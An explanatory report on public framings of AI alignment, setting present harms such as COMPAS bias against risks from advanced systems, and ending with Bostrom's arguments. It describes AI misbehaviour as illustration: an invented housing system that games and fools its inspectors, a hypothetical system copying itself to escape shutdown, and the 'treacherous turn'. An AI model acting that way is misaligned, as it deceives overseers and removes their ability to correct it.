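# How AI alignment is explained to the public: present-day bias and the risks of advanced systems

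## What the dispute is about

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend and value, not only what its training rewarded. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and the chatbot learns to praise every business plan because praise earns high ratings. A user who wanted an honest opinion then loses money on a bad plan that the chatbot praised.

Journalists, authors, companies and governments have to explain alignment problems to people who will never read a technical paper, and they disagree about where to begin. Some begin with damage that AI systems do now, such as discrimination in hiring, and others with the danger that people will lose control of systems far more capable than today's. The dispute is partly about resources. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a struggle over attention, public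 awareness, preparedness and funding.

### The terms

"What people intend and value" does not specify which people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. These can conflict, as when a shop's chatbot benefits the shop by talking customers into purchases they regret. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also requires, in its definition, that the system keep doing what people want as it becomes more capable.

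Developers cannot write "what people want" directly into a program, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. A video site, for example, might use minutes watched as a proxy for viewer satisfaction. A specification failure occurs when a system does well on the goal it was given but badly on the goal its makers meant, as when the video site keeps people watching clips they later wish they had skipped. Researchers have many names for this and related failures, including goal misspecification, specification gaming, reward hacking and "goodharting". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats them as technically different versions of a similar failure. One of its examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

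Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or outcomes of an AI system that disadvantage a group of people, as when a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men. Bias and specification failure are distinct but overlap. If the program was meant to find good workers but learned to copy the unfair decisions of past managers, the bias is a specification failure, because those decisions were a bad proxy for the goal. But if the employer wants to keep women out and the program does so, it is biased without any specification failure.

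Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, including discrimination, deception, lost work and harm to children. For example, a teenager's classmates might use an image generator to make a fake nude picture of her. Advanced-system risk is the danger that AI systems much more capable than today's will escape human control. Engineers might try to shut down a system that runs a company's network and find that it has copied itself to machines they cannot reach. Bengio and colleagues speak of loss of control when there is "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also discusses "passive" loss of control, in which the system need not resist, but people gradually lose control because they rely on AI for so many important decisions.

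Existential risk is a risk of human extinction, such as from a pandemic with no survivors, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI system could escape control and black out a city for a week without posing such a risk. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, note that some writers also call a risk existential when it threatens the survival of one person or one community.

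### Near-term and long-term

Many writers sort these worries into "near-term" and "long-term". The terms literally describe when a harm occurs, but people also use them for at least two other distinctions: how certain the harm is, and whether it comes from a weak or a capable system.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) collected published definitions of near- and long-term AI issues and found that some switch criteria partway through. One researcher defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. Two other researchers defined long-term concerns as the "less certain" ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone also found that severity is sometimes a criterion, since "long-term" is often used to mean "catastrophic".

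Neither label distinguishes a system that malfunctions from one that a person misuses. When a criminal clones a voice to rob a pensioner, the system does what the criminal intends. Someone who used a far more capable system to design a biological weapon might also have full control of it. Bengio and colleagues therefore put malicious use and malfunctions in separate categories, and count loss of control as a malfunction. A headline about "long-term AI risk" could refer to a system that no one can control or to one that someone deliberately uses to cause harm.

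Two examples show how badly the labels "near-term" and "long-term" now fit. Loss of control is the standard "long-term" worry, but Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that forecasts of transformative AI, which ran to decades as late as 2021, had often shrunk to single-digit years by 2024. The forecasts may be wrong, but a researcher who holds one is worried about something expected within ten years. Häggström proposes dropping the term "long-term". Credit scoring is the standard "near-term" worry. If a credit-scoring program refuses loans to one neighbourhood for twenty years, families there may have no houses to leave to their children, so a simple system already in use can cause harm that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone fear that researchers neglect lasting injustice from current systems because it fits under neither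 label.

The confusion has muddled at least one well-known exchange, between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni replied with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. But as two other researchers pointed out, Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the two men really disagreed about whether work on the risk was important and feasible today, and that the argument about dates obscured this.

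Bristow and colleagues add that the labels are insulting. "Near-term" can suggest that people who care about discrimination are short-sighted, and "long-term" lets others credit themselves with foresight. They also object to the alternatives. Reserving "safety" for extinction risks implies that biased policing does not endanger anyone, and "misalignment" is a mild word for a program that causes someone to lose a job. "Present harms" and "advanced-system risk" are at least plainer, since they refer to damage already done and to the kind of system people fear.

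### Framing and agenda-setting

Two ideas from communication research help explain why the order of explanation matters. The first is framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters covering foreign news during the cold war presented a civil war abroad as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

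The same four jobs appear in an invented story about AI. A city housing office gives its repair requests to an AI system and instructs it to close as many as possible each week. Six months later, an auditor finds that the system marks a request "resolved" whenever a tenant fails to answer an automated English-language message within a day. Tenants in the district with the largest number of recent immigrants have waited longest for heating. The office had added a check to catch false closures, but the system had learned to word its records so that they passed. Two reporters read the audit.

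| | "Repair software left immigrant families in the cold" | "City's AI learned to fool its inspectors" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Families went without heating because of the language they speak | A system deceived the people who supervised it |
| Cause | Officials bought software to save money and never consulted tenants | Developers cannot yet specify a goal precisely or see how a system pursues it |
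| Moral judgement | The city discriminated and owes the tenants redress | The developer was reckless to release a system it did not understand |
| Remedy | Compensation, audits for bias, a human to appeal to | Tests for deception, and limits on more capable systems until they pass |

One reporter writes about the families the software left cold, and the other writes about how it fooled inspectors. Both have the facts right, but someone who reads only one story won't learn about the other problem. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a text includes. Here they matter for policy because compensating the families would not stop the next system from evading its overseers, and a system could pass every test for deception and still serve one district worse than another.

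Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. Wording alone can have a large effect, as in an experiment he drew on by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of the volunteers who read that a programme would save 200, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, compared with 22 percent of those who read that 400 would die under the same programme. The two housing stories differ in their facts as well as their wording, and their readers, unlike the volunteers, may already have firm views about city officials or machines.

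Agenda-setting is the influence that the amount of news coverage has on which issues people consider important, whatever opinions they then form. The classic test is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured the space and time that nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasters gave to each issue. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the voters' answers was +.967, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their hypothesis came from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

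As McCombs and Shaw acknowledged, the correlation does not prove that coverage shaped the public's priorities. It rests on a handful of main issues, and the interviews took place in the same weeks as the coverage, so editors could have been following the public. Better evidence came later. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 later studies, including laboratory experiments and surveys that interviewed the same people more than once, with most correlations at +.50 or above. The influence is strongest among people who find a subject relevant and feel unsure about it, which probably describes many readers of news about AI. It has limits, though, since saturation coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky did not lead Americans to judge his presidency by it.

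Agenda-setting research suggests that if newspapers ran ten articles on extinction for every one on biased hiring, readers would rank extinction higher than they otherwise would. But they would not necessarily care less about hiring. The claim that talk of existential risk reduces concern for present harms, or action on them, is called the distraction hypothesis, and it needs separate evidence.

### Two camps

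Most people who study present harms work in the field of AI ethics, and most who study the risks of advanced systems work in AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and describes how engineers later turned the two men's fears about superhuman machines into technical problems such as reward hacking. Effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with the resources available, shaped the field's priorities. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and its researchers asked whose interests a system served. According to the paper, AI safety treats alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics treats it as a problem of justice.

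Outsiders could miss the difference. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2022 that until recently he had thought the two names meant much the same thing. He had since learned that the communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in the Monty Python film. The dispute became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Researchers on present harms objected that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of real ones.

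Häggström, who sympathizes with AI safety, attributes the hostility mainly to competition for attention and finds that demands for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's survey of 3,555 research papers gives some support for this imbalance. It found that 1.48 percent of ethics papers rejected the other field's framing outright, compared with 0.34 percent of safety papers. Both shares are tiny, and they are approximate because a language model classified the papers and the researchers at first agreed with it only moderately. The more striking result is that 95.4 percent of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field.

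Bristow and colleagues call the division into two hostile camps a caricature and a "false binary". In the stereotype, an ethics person cares about inequality, blames society and thinks AI is overhyped, while an alignment person cares about extinction, sees a technical problem and believes the hype. Real people combine these views in different ways. Someone can think both that AI companies have too much power and that their products may escape control. Security professionals, open-source programmers and enthusiasts for faster development fit neither type, and the left and the right each include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. The supposed camps also agree on a good deal, including the harm done by commercial competition and the need for regulation.

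The three authors acknowledge that the differences are real. They think the deepest disagreement is about how likely uncontrollable AI is, because judgements about urgency and money follow from it. People also differ in their values, with some prioritising the protection of the greatest number of people, including future generations, and others wanting to attend first to those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

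Roytburg and Miller would say the divide is more than rhetorical. In 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, they found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. But they also found that 51 percent of researchers with at least two papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields. Researchers in the two fields rarely write together, but that is poor evidence that they hold opposing beliefs.

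### Four positions and six questions

People who explain alignment to the public take one of four positions. Some put present harms first, while others put the risks of advanced systems first. A third group holds that the two are the same problem at different levels of capability. A fourth rejects both emphases and treats AI as an ordinary technology, to be managed much as societies have managed earlier ones.

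The dispute is partly about values, which no survey will settle. But it also involves claims that evidence can test, and six questions cover most of these. Can we learn anything about far more capable systems from the failures of today's? What does the press cover? Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms? Which messages influence the public? Do warnings of catastrophe benefit the companies that build AI? Which concerns have reached law and public institutions?

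## The case for putting present harms first

Writers who put present harms first usually begin with a particular program and the people it has hurt. The example that did most to spread this approach is a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

### "Machine Bias"

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article on the non-profit news site ProPublica, called the software COMPAS "biased against blacks" in its subheading and opened with two arrests. In 2014 Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old in Florida, and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter, then dropped them when a woman ran after them shouting. The previous summer Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. Prater had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden had only juvenile misdemeanours. COMPAS rated Borden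 a high risk of reoffending and Prater a low one. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

COMPAS, made by a company called Northpointe, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Judges in Broward County, where Borden lived, could consult it when deciding whom to release before trial, and judges in Wisconsin saw it at sentencing. One Wisconsin judge sentenced Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. Zilly's lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in the county jail, but the judge looked at Zilly's scores, said they were "about as bad as it could be" and gave him two years in state prison. The judge later cut this to 18 months, the sentence he thought he would have given without COMPAS.

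Any method of prediction will sometimes be wrong, so stories like these can't show that a score is biased. ProPublica's reporters therefore checked thousands of scores against what happened next, as *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. Through a public records request, they obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people, 11,757 of whom were scored before trial. They matched names and dates of birth to court records and counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as having reoffended, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They had two full years of records for 7,214 people, and counted scores of 5 or more as "higher risk".

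| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

The article based its argument on the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk, and among those who did, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled lower risk. Differences in criminal record did not fully explain the gap. Among defendants of the same age and sex, with similar records and the same outcome two years later, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely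 to get a higher score.

Northpointe relied on the last row. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company argued that a higher-risk label meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten people with the label reoffended in each. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the score on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by checking that each score level went with the same chance of reoffending for both groups. This matters because if a 7 meant a 60 percent risk for white defendants and a 40 percent risk for Black ones, a judge who read the two scores alike would be treating Black defendants as more dangerous than they were.

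### Why both could be right

Each side had a sensible definition of fairness, and the data supported each side on its own definition. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this was no accident. Her proof is a single equation, which holds for any test that sorts people into two groups:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the proportion of a group who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value, the proportion of flagged people who reoffend.

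The equation follows from the definitions of its terms. Multiplying p by (1 − FNR) gives the share of the whole group that the test flags correctly. The middle term is the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones, which is 40/60 if 60 percent of flags are correct. Multiplying by this ratio gives the share of the group flagged wrongly, and dividing by (1 − p) converts that to a share of the people who never reoffended.

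Suppose a test is used on two groups of 3,000 people that differ only in their base rates of reoffending. In both groups, 60 percent of the people the test flags go on to reoffend, and the test misses 35 percent of the reoffenders.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of those) | 975 | 780 |
| All flagged, if 60% of flags are correct | 1,625 | 1,300 |
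| Wrongly flagged | 650 | 520 |
| Do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 650/1,500 = 43% | 520/1,800 = 29% |

An innocent person in the first group is 1.5 times as likely to get the label, although the test has no rule that treats the groups differently. The first group has more reoffenders, so the test flags more people in it, some of them wrongly, and those errors fall on a smaller number of innocent people. When reoffending rates differ, a test whose flags are equally reliable in both groups cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both, unless it makes no mistakes. In Broward County the reoffending rates were 51 and 39 percent, so Northpointe could not have kept the last row of ProPublica's table equal across the groups while also equalizing the two rows above it.

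A trade-off is unavoidable, and Chouldechova worked out the consequences of each choice. Suppose Northpointe had kept its flags equally reliable for both groups and also lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants. The score would then have missed about 70 percent of Black reoffenders, compared with 28 percent in ProPublica's data. Letting the flags be slightly less reliable for one group would reduce accuracy much less, and she thought this might be preferable in some cases. It could mean setting different cut-offs, so that a score of 5 counts as high risk for a white defendant but not for a Black one, which many people would also call unfair.

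Leaving the error rates unequal also harms people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova considered a rule under which every high-risk defendant receives the maximum sentence and every low-risk defendant the minimum. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the average extra punishment for a Black defendant compared with a white one is then the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the sentences are a year apart, that is about eleven weeks by ProPublica's figures. Corbett-Davies et al. (2016) wrote in the *Washington Post* that the dispute centres on the ethical question of what it means for an algorithm to be fair.

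None of this shows that COMPAS is fair. The equation takes the base rates as given, and those come from arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so many offenders never enter the data. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones who do the same things, the gap between 51 and 39 percent partly reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will overstate the danger from Black offenders. Separately, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in their two-year sample. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and changes the predictive values, but the false positive and false negative rates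 hardly change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### What readers were told

Popular accounts repeated the error rates and the secrecy of the formula but mostly left out the reason for the error rates. ProPublica did report the other side. *Machine Bias* says that the program made mistakes "at roughly the same rate but in very different ways", and the companion article gives the 63 and 59 percent. But readers saw "biased against blacks" before they reached that sentence, and they had to open a second, technical article to find the percentages. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, a campaign group's summary, repeats the findings about wrongly labelled defendants and Northpointe's refusal to share its calculations.

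The mathematics eventually reached a wider public, but as evidence for one side of the dispute. ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* reported the new proofs that two kinds of fairness conflict and presented them as a far-reaching critique of such scores. In January 2017, the Wisconsin State Public Defender, whose lawyers represent people with COMPAS scores, passed the article on as new research "to support a racial bias challenge to COMPAS". That reading isn't wrong, because a court that insists on equally reliable labels does accept more false alarms for the group with more arrests. But someone who read only the headline might conclude that a better-behaved company could have avoided the problem.

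Public accounts also got a smaller detail wrong. *Machine Bias* traces the scores to 137 questions, such as how many of a defendant's friends take drugs, and later accounts repeated that number. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* later stated that the risk score uses six inputs and that most of the questions assess what help a defendant needs. Readers had no way to check because the formula was secret.

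The story left out a conflict that matters a good deal for alignment. People wanted a fair score to meet two requirements, but no score could meet both, so the problem could not be solved just by fixing a prejudiced program. Someone had to decide which requirement to give up before a programmer could write anything. In Broward County, nobody had asked the public, and the defendants did not know there had been a choice.

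### The books

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, welcomed the investigation the day after it appeared. Her post on the blog mathbabe, *ProPublica report* (2016), carried the heading "recidivism risk models are racist" and noted that her forthcoming book covered the same kind of model. The book, *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), gave general readers a theory of such cases. O'Neil calls a harmful model a "weapon of math destruction" and identifies it by three features: the people it scores cannot see how it works, it is used on a large scale, and it does damage. She also describes how a model can help create the evidence that appears to confirm it. A high score keeps a man in prison longer, he comes out with fewer job prospects, and if he then reoffends, the prediction is counted as a success.

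One of O'Neil's examples is a specification failure, though she does not use the language of alignment. Washington's school district dismissed Sarah Wysocki, a teacher whom parents and her principal praised, because, according to a formula, her pupils' test scores had risen too little. Wysocki suspected that teachers at the children's previous schools had inflated the earlier scores by correcting answers. If so, she lost her job because other teachers had cheated. O'Neil is concerned with crude models that powerful institutions trust too much, and her book does not discuss superintelligent machines.

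*Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), by the information scholar Safiya Noble, also does not discuss extinction. In 2011 Noble searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography at the top of the results. Google later changed the results for that search, but Noble thought that fixing results one at a time did not address the cause. She argued that people treat a search engine like a library, while the company runs it as an advertising business and will favor advertisers when their interests conflict with those of users. She proposed regulation and publicly funded alternatives. In the terms of this report, she was asking whose intentions a system is aligned with, and she thought better engineering would not change the answer.

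The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini took up the subject as a student at MIT, after face-detection software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru then published *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and used them to test how well commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8 percent at Microsoft, 34.5 percent at Face++ and 34.7 percent at IBM. Averages had hidden this gap because a program can do well overall while doing badly on a group that makes up little of the test.

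*Gender Shades* is better evidence than COMPAS that present harms can be remedied now. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test about a year later, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent, Face++'s to 4.1 and IBM's to 17. The companies faced no trade-off like the one in Chouldechova's equation, because the programs could get better at recognising Black women without getting worse at recognising anyone else. But Buolamwini warns against settling for accuracy, because police can also use an accurate face-recognition system to track people who have done nothing wrong.

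By 2023, when Buolamwini published *Unmasking AI*, a writer on AI bias could no longer leave out extinction. In the book, she contests the word "existential". When she hears of existential risk, she thinks of people AI already endangers, such as someone police arrest after a false face match. She objects to ranking hypothetical deaths above existing harms, because money and legislators' attention follow the ranking, but she does not object to preventing lethal AI systems. She also suggests that companies afraid their products could end humanity might choose not to release them.

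*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, is much more hostile. Hanna works at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google. In a 2023 Scientific American essay, Bender and Hanna had accused corporate labs of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to draw regulators' attention to imaginary dangers. In the book, they argue that people who promise AI will save the world and people who fear it will end it believe the same myth, that the machine has a mind. They say a chatbot produces plausible text without understanding any of it. On this view, there is nothing in a chatbot to align, and a company that talks about its model's values is avoiding questions about the company's values.

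That is the weakest part of the book, because it depends on how capable the systems are, and they have become much more capable than the description suggests. A program can also pursue a badly chosen goal without understanding anything, like the formula that got Wysocki fired. The book's complaints about surveillance, unpaid use of artists' work and chatbots in place of public services don't depend on that part. A landlord's screening program can turn away a good tenant whether or not it understands the application.

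Karen Hao, a journalist, gives more weight to the fear of extinction as an influence on events. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, she compares the largest AI companies to colonial empires that take land, labour and other people's property in the name of progress. She finds that some OpenAI employees expected advanced AI to bring paradise while others feared catastrophe, and she argues that both groups thought the technology so important that the right people had to build it first. She also reports that Kenyan workers were paid very little to read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such material out of its products. In her account, making the products safe for users harmed these workers.

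Writers on present harms can get their facts wrong. Hao's book greatly overstated how much water a proposed Google data centre in Chile would use compared with the people of the surrounding district. After the blogger Andy Masley pointed to the figure in 2025, Hao acknowledged that it came from a mix-up of units. A reader could find the error because the data centre, the district and the water company all exist, whereas nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction in this way.

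### The argument against leading with extinction

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Gebru, Bender and their co-authors, so they had a particular reason to answer it. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) is the most compact version of the case for putting present harms first.

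They pointed to harms that were already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media spreading rapidly, and power concentrating in a few hands. They said the people harmed included migrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering a chatbot's output, and artists whose pictures companies had used without paying. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", and they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" moved the blame from a company to its product. They wanted companies to label synthetic media, disclose what data they train on and answer for what their products do, all of which a legislature could require at once.

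Zilly's case has the same features. It involves a man, a sentence, a judge and a company, and an appeal could shorten the sentence. A warning about extinction has none of these yet. No one has suffered the harm, so no one can sue over it or describe it to a committee, and if it happens there will be no compensation. A writer who wants the public to act therefore has strong reasons to begin with Zilly.

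The statement is less fair to the letter. It says the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms, but the letter did ask whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda, and it called for liability when AI causes harm. The statement's authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed first. They objected to its priorities and emphasis. Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, made the moral argument to Reuters: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

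*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) develops this point about privilege into a longer argument. The people who warn of extinction come mostly from the technology industry and from effective altruism, and both groups are disproportionately white, male and Western. Jecker, a bioethicist, remarked in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the industry don't have to worry about a racist algorithm denying them parole. The industry also has a financial interest in how the public sees AI. These facts don't make the warnings false, but they are reasons to ask who is missing from the discussion. The paper points to Mozambique, where the average household generated no data points in 2018, while the average American household could generate one every six seconds. Systems trained on such data will have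 very little information about Mozambique.

Jecker and her co-authors also question the consistency of people who want to halt AI to prevent extinction. Nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections could also kill on an enormous scale, and they assume that these are at least as likely as AI to do so. They argue that someone who would stop AI research but does little about nuclear weapons should explain the difference. Stopping research would also sacrifice benefits, since AI has already helped scientists discover two new antibiotics. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about likelihood, but the paper gives no figures for it, and the people who fear advanced AI most would reject it.

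They conclude by calling for a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, and they discuss how to reduce it, for example by building safety into a system early. Very little of this moderation reached the general reader. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a blog post presenting the paper to the public, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) ask why anyone would worry about algorithmic bias "when we face a robot apocalypse", and say the remedy is to work with people left behind, not to gaze at the distant future. The university's press release begins with "spotlight-seeking luminaries". The paper was simplified for the public, as *Machine Bias* had been, but this time the authors did some of the simplifying themselves.

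All these writers assume that attention is scarce, so a senator who spends an hour on rogue machines has less time for biased ones. There are signs that the two concerns compete for money. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that big companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The assumption looks doubtful for the public, since survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, went against it. An essay in Noema argues for the same priority without assuming scarcity. It contends that an AI system is more likely to cause mass death by being flawed and put in the wrong role, such as controlling nuclear weapons, than by being superintelligent, so work on present problems also protects against the worst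 outcomes.

Bender also objects to how journalists describe the dispute. In a post that OODA Loop excerpted, she recalls two reporters asking her about the "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. The word implies that the two were once a single field, which she denies. Roytburg and Miller's account of two fields with separate founders and separate questions suggests she is right. "Schism" also implies that both sides have some legitimacy, whereas Bender sees researchers who document actual harm on one side and people "making a lot of noise" about a fantasy on the other. A reporter who accepted her description would quote the second group far less often.

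### "Big bang, low bar"

The journal *Nature* was the most prominent institution to take this position. Its June 2023 editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and that serious discussion of actual risks was constructive. Jecker and her colleagues wanted to widen the conversation, but the editors went further and wanted part of it to stop.

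The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to them in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He appeals to a rule of safety engineering that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms admit many people with harmless chest pains because sending home one patient with a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts instead risk acquitting guilty people, because their worst mistake is to convict an innocent person. In both places, the burden of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. Price argues that with extinction, the burden falls on whoever wants to set the danger aside.

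Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. They could not prove it, and NASA officials were "appalled" by the advice. The launch went ahead, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, while its engineers put the real chance nearer 1 in 100. Commercial flying has perhaps one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might threaten the species. To dismiss the warnings about AI, the editors would have needed to be extraordinarily sure that the warnings were wrong, and some came from leading experts such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

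Price admits that the shuttle is an imperfect comparison. Its engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has built the AI systems in question and the experts disagree about them. He also considers two objections to the rule itself. The first is that the probabilities are guesses. Price answers that they usually are when people have to decide about something new, and that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to rely on either. The second is that the rule would let anyone forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this would be a problem if the probability were minute, but he says the probabilities people have claimed for AI are "very far from tiny".

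Price's argument is effective against *Nature*'s title. Uncertainty about a grave danger is a reason to keep studying it, and harm from biased software today is no evidence about what a far more capable system would do. The argument is less effective against Gebru, Buolamwini and Jecker. They can accept that society should keep watch for a catastrophe and still hold that a newspaper explaining AI should start with Zilly, because a rule about which risks to ignore does not determine which to mention first. Price wants a community that works on both kinds of risk, and he calls the polarisation between the two camps an unnecessary distraction. But his argument requires the chance of disaster to be more than negligible, and he relies on the experts who are worried to establish that.

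## The case for putting advanced-system risk first

Price's rule matters only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is more than negligible. People who put advanced systems first argue that it is, and they make versions of the same argument in most of their books, letters and films. Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins with the claim that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. He had already named this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

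Bostrom argues that even a truly intelligent machine might keep pursuing a goal after noticing that it was cruel or pointless. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Likewise, a machine could know everything about human morality without acting on any of it.

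The thesis concerns only what is possible. John Danaher, who writes the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), stresses that Bostrom supposes a superintelligence *could* have fixed and overwhelming goals, which is far from showing that it would. To get from possible goals to predictable behaviour, Bostrom adds a claim he calls instrumental convergence: some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. For example, a system that runs a port's cranes will unload more ships if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it has more computing power and equipment. Bostrom compares such steps to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but people with very different aims all do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of those aims.

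The system is dangerous only if some of these useful steps harm people, a premise that Danaher found implicit in the paper and spelled out in Philosophical Disquisitions (2012). The port's managers may want to switch the system off, and they use electricity and land that it could use for cranes.

A mistake in a weak system's goal hardly matters, since an engineer can unplug the system. Bostrom is worried about a system that plans far better than any human and can invent new technologies. Even a small mistake in its goal could then be disastrous. In one of the book's examples, the designers ask for a machine that makes people smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. The designers cannot correct the mistake afterwards, because a corrected machine would stop producing grins, which gives the existing one a reason to resist. Earlier testing might not reveal the problem. While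 a machine is weak, behaving well is the best way for it to avoid correction, and it may stop behaving well once it is strong enough to prevent correction by force. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

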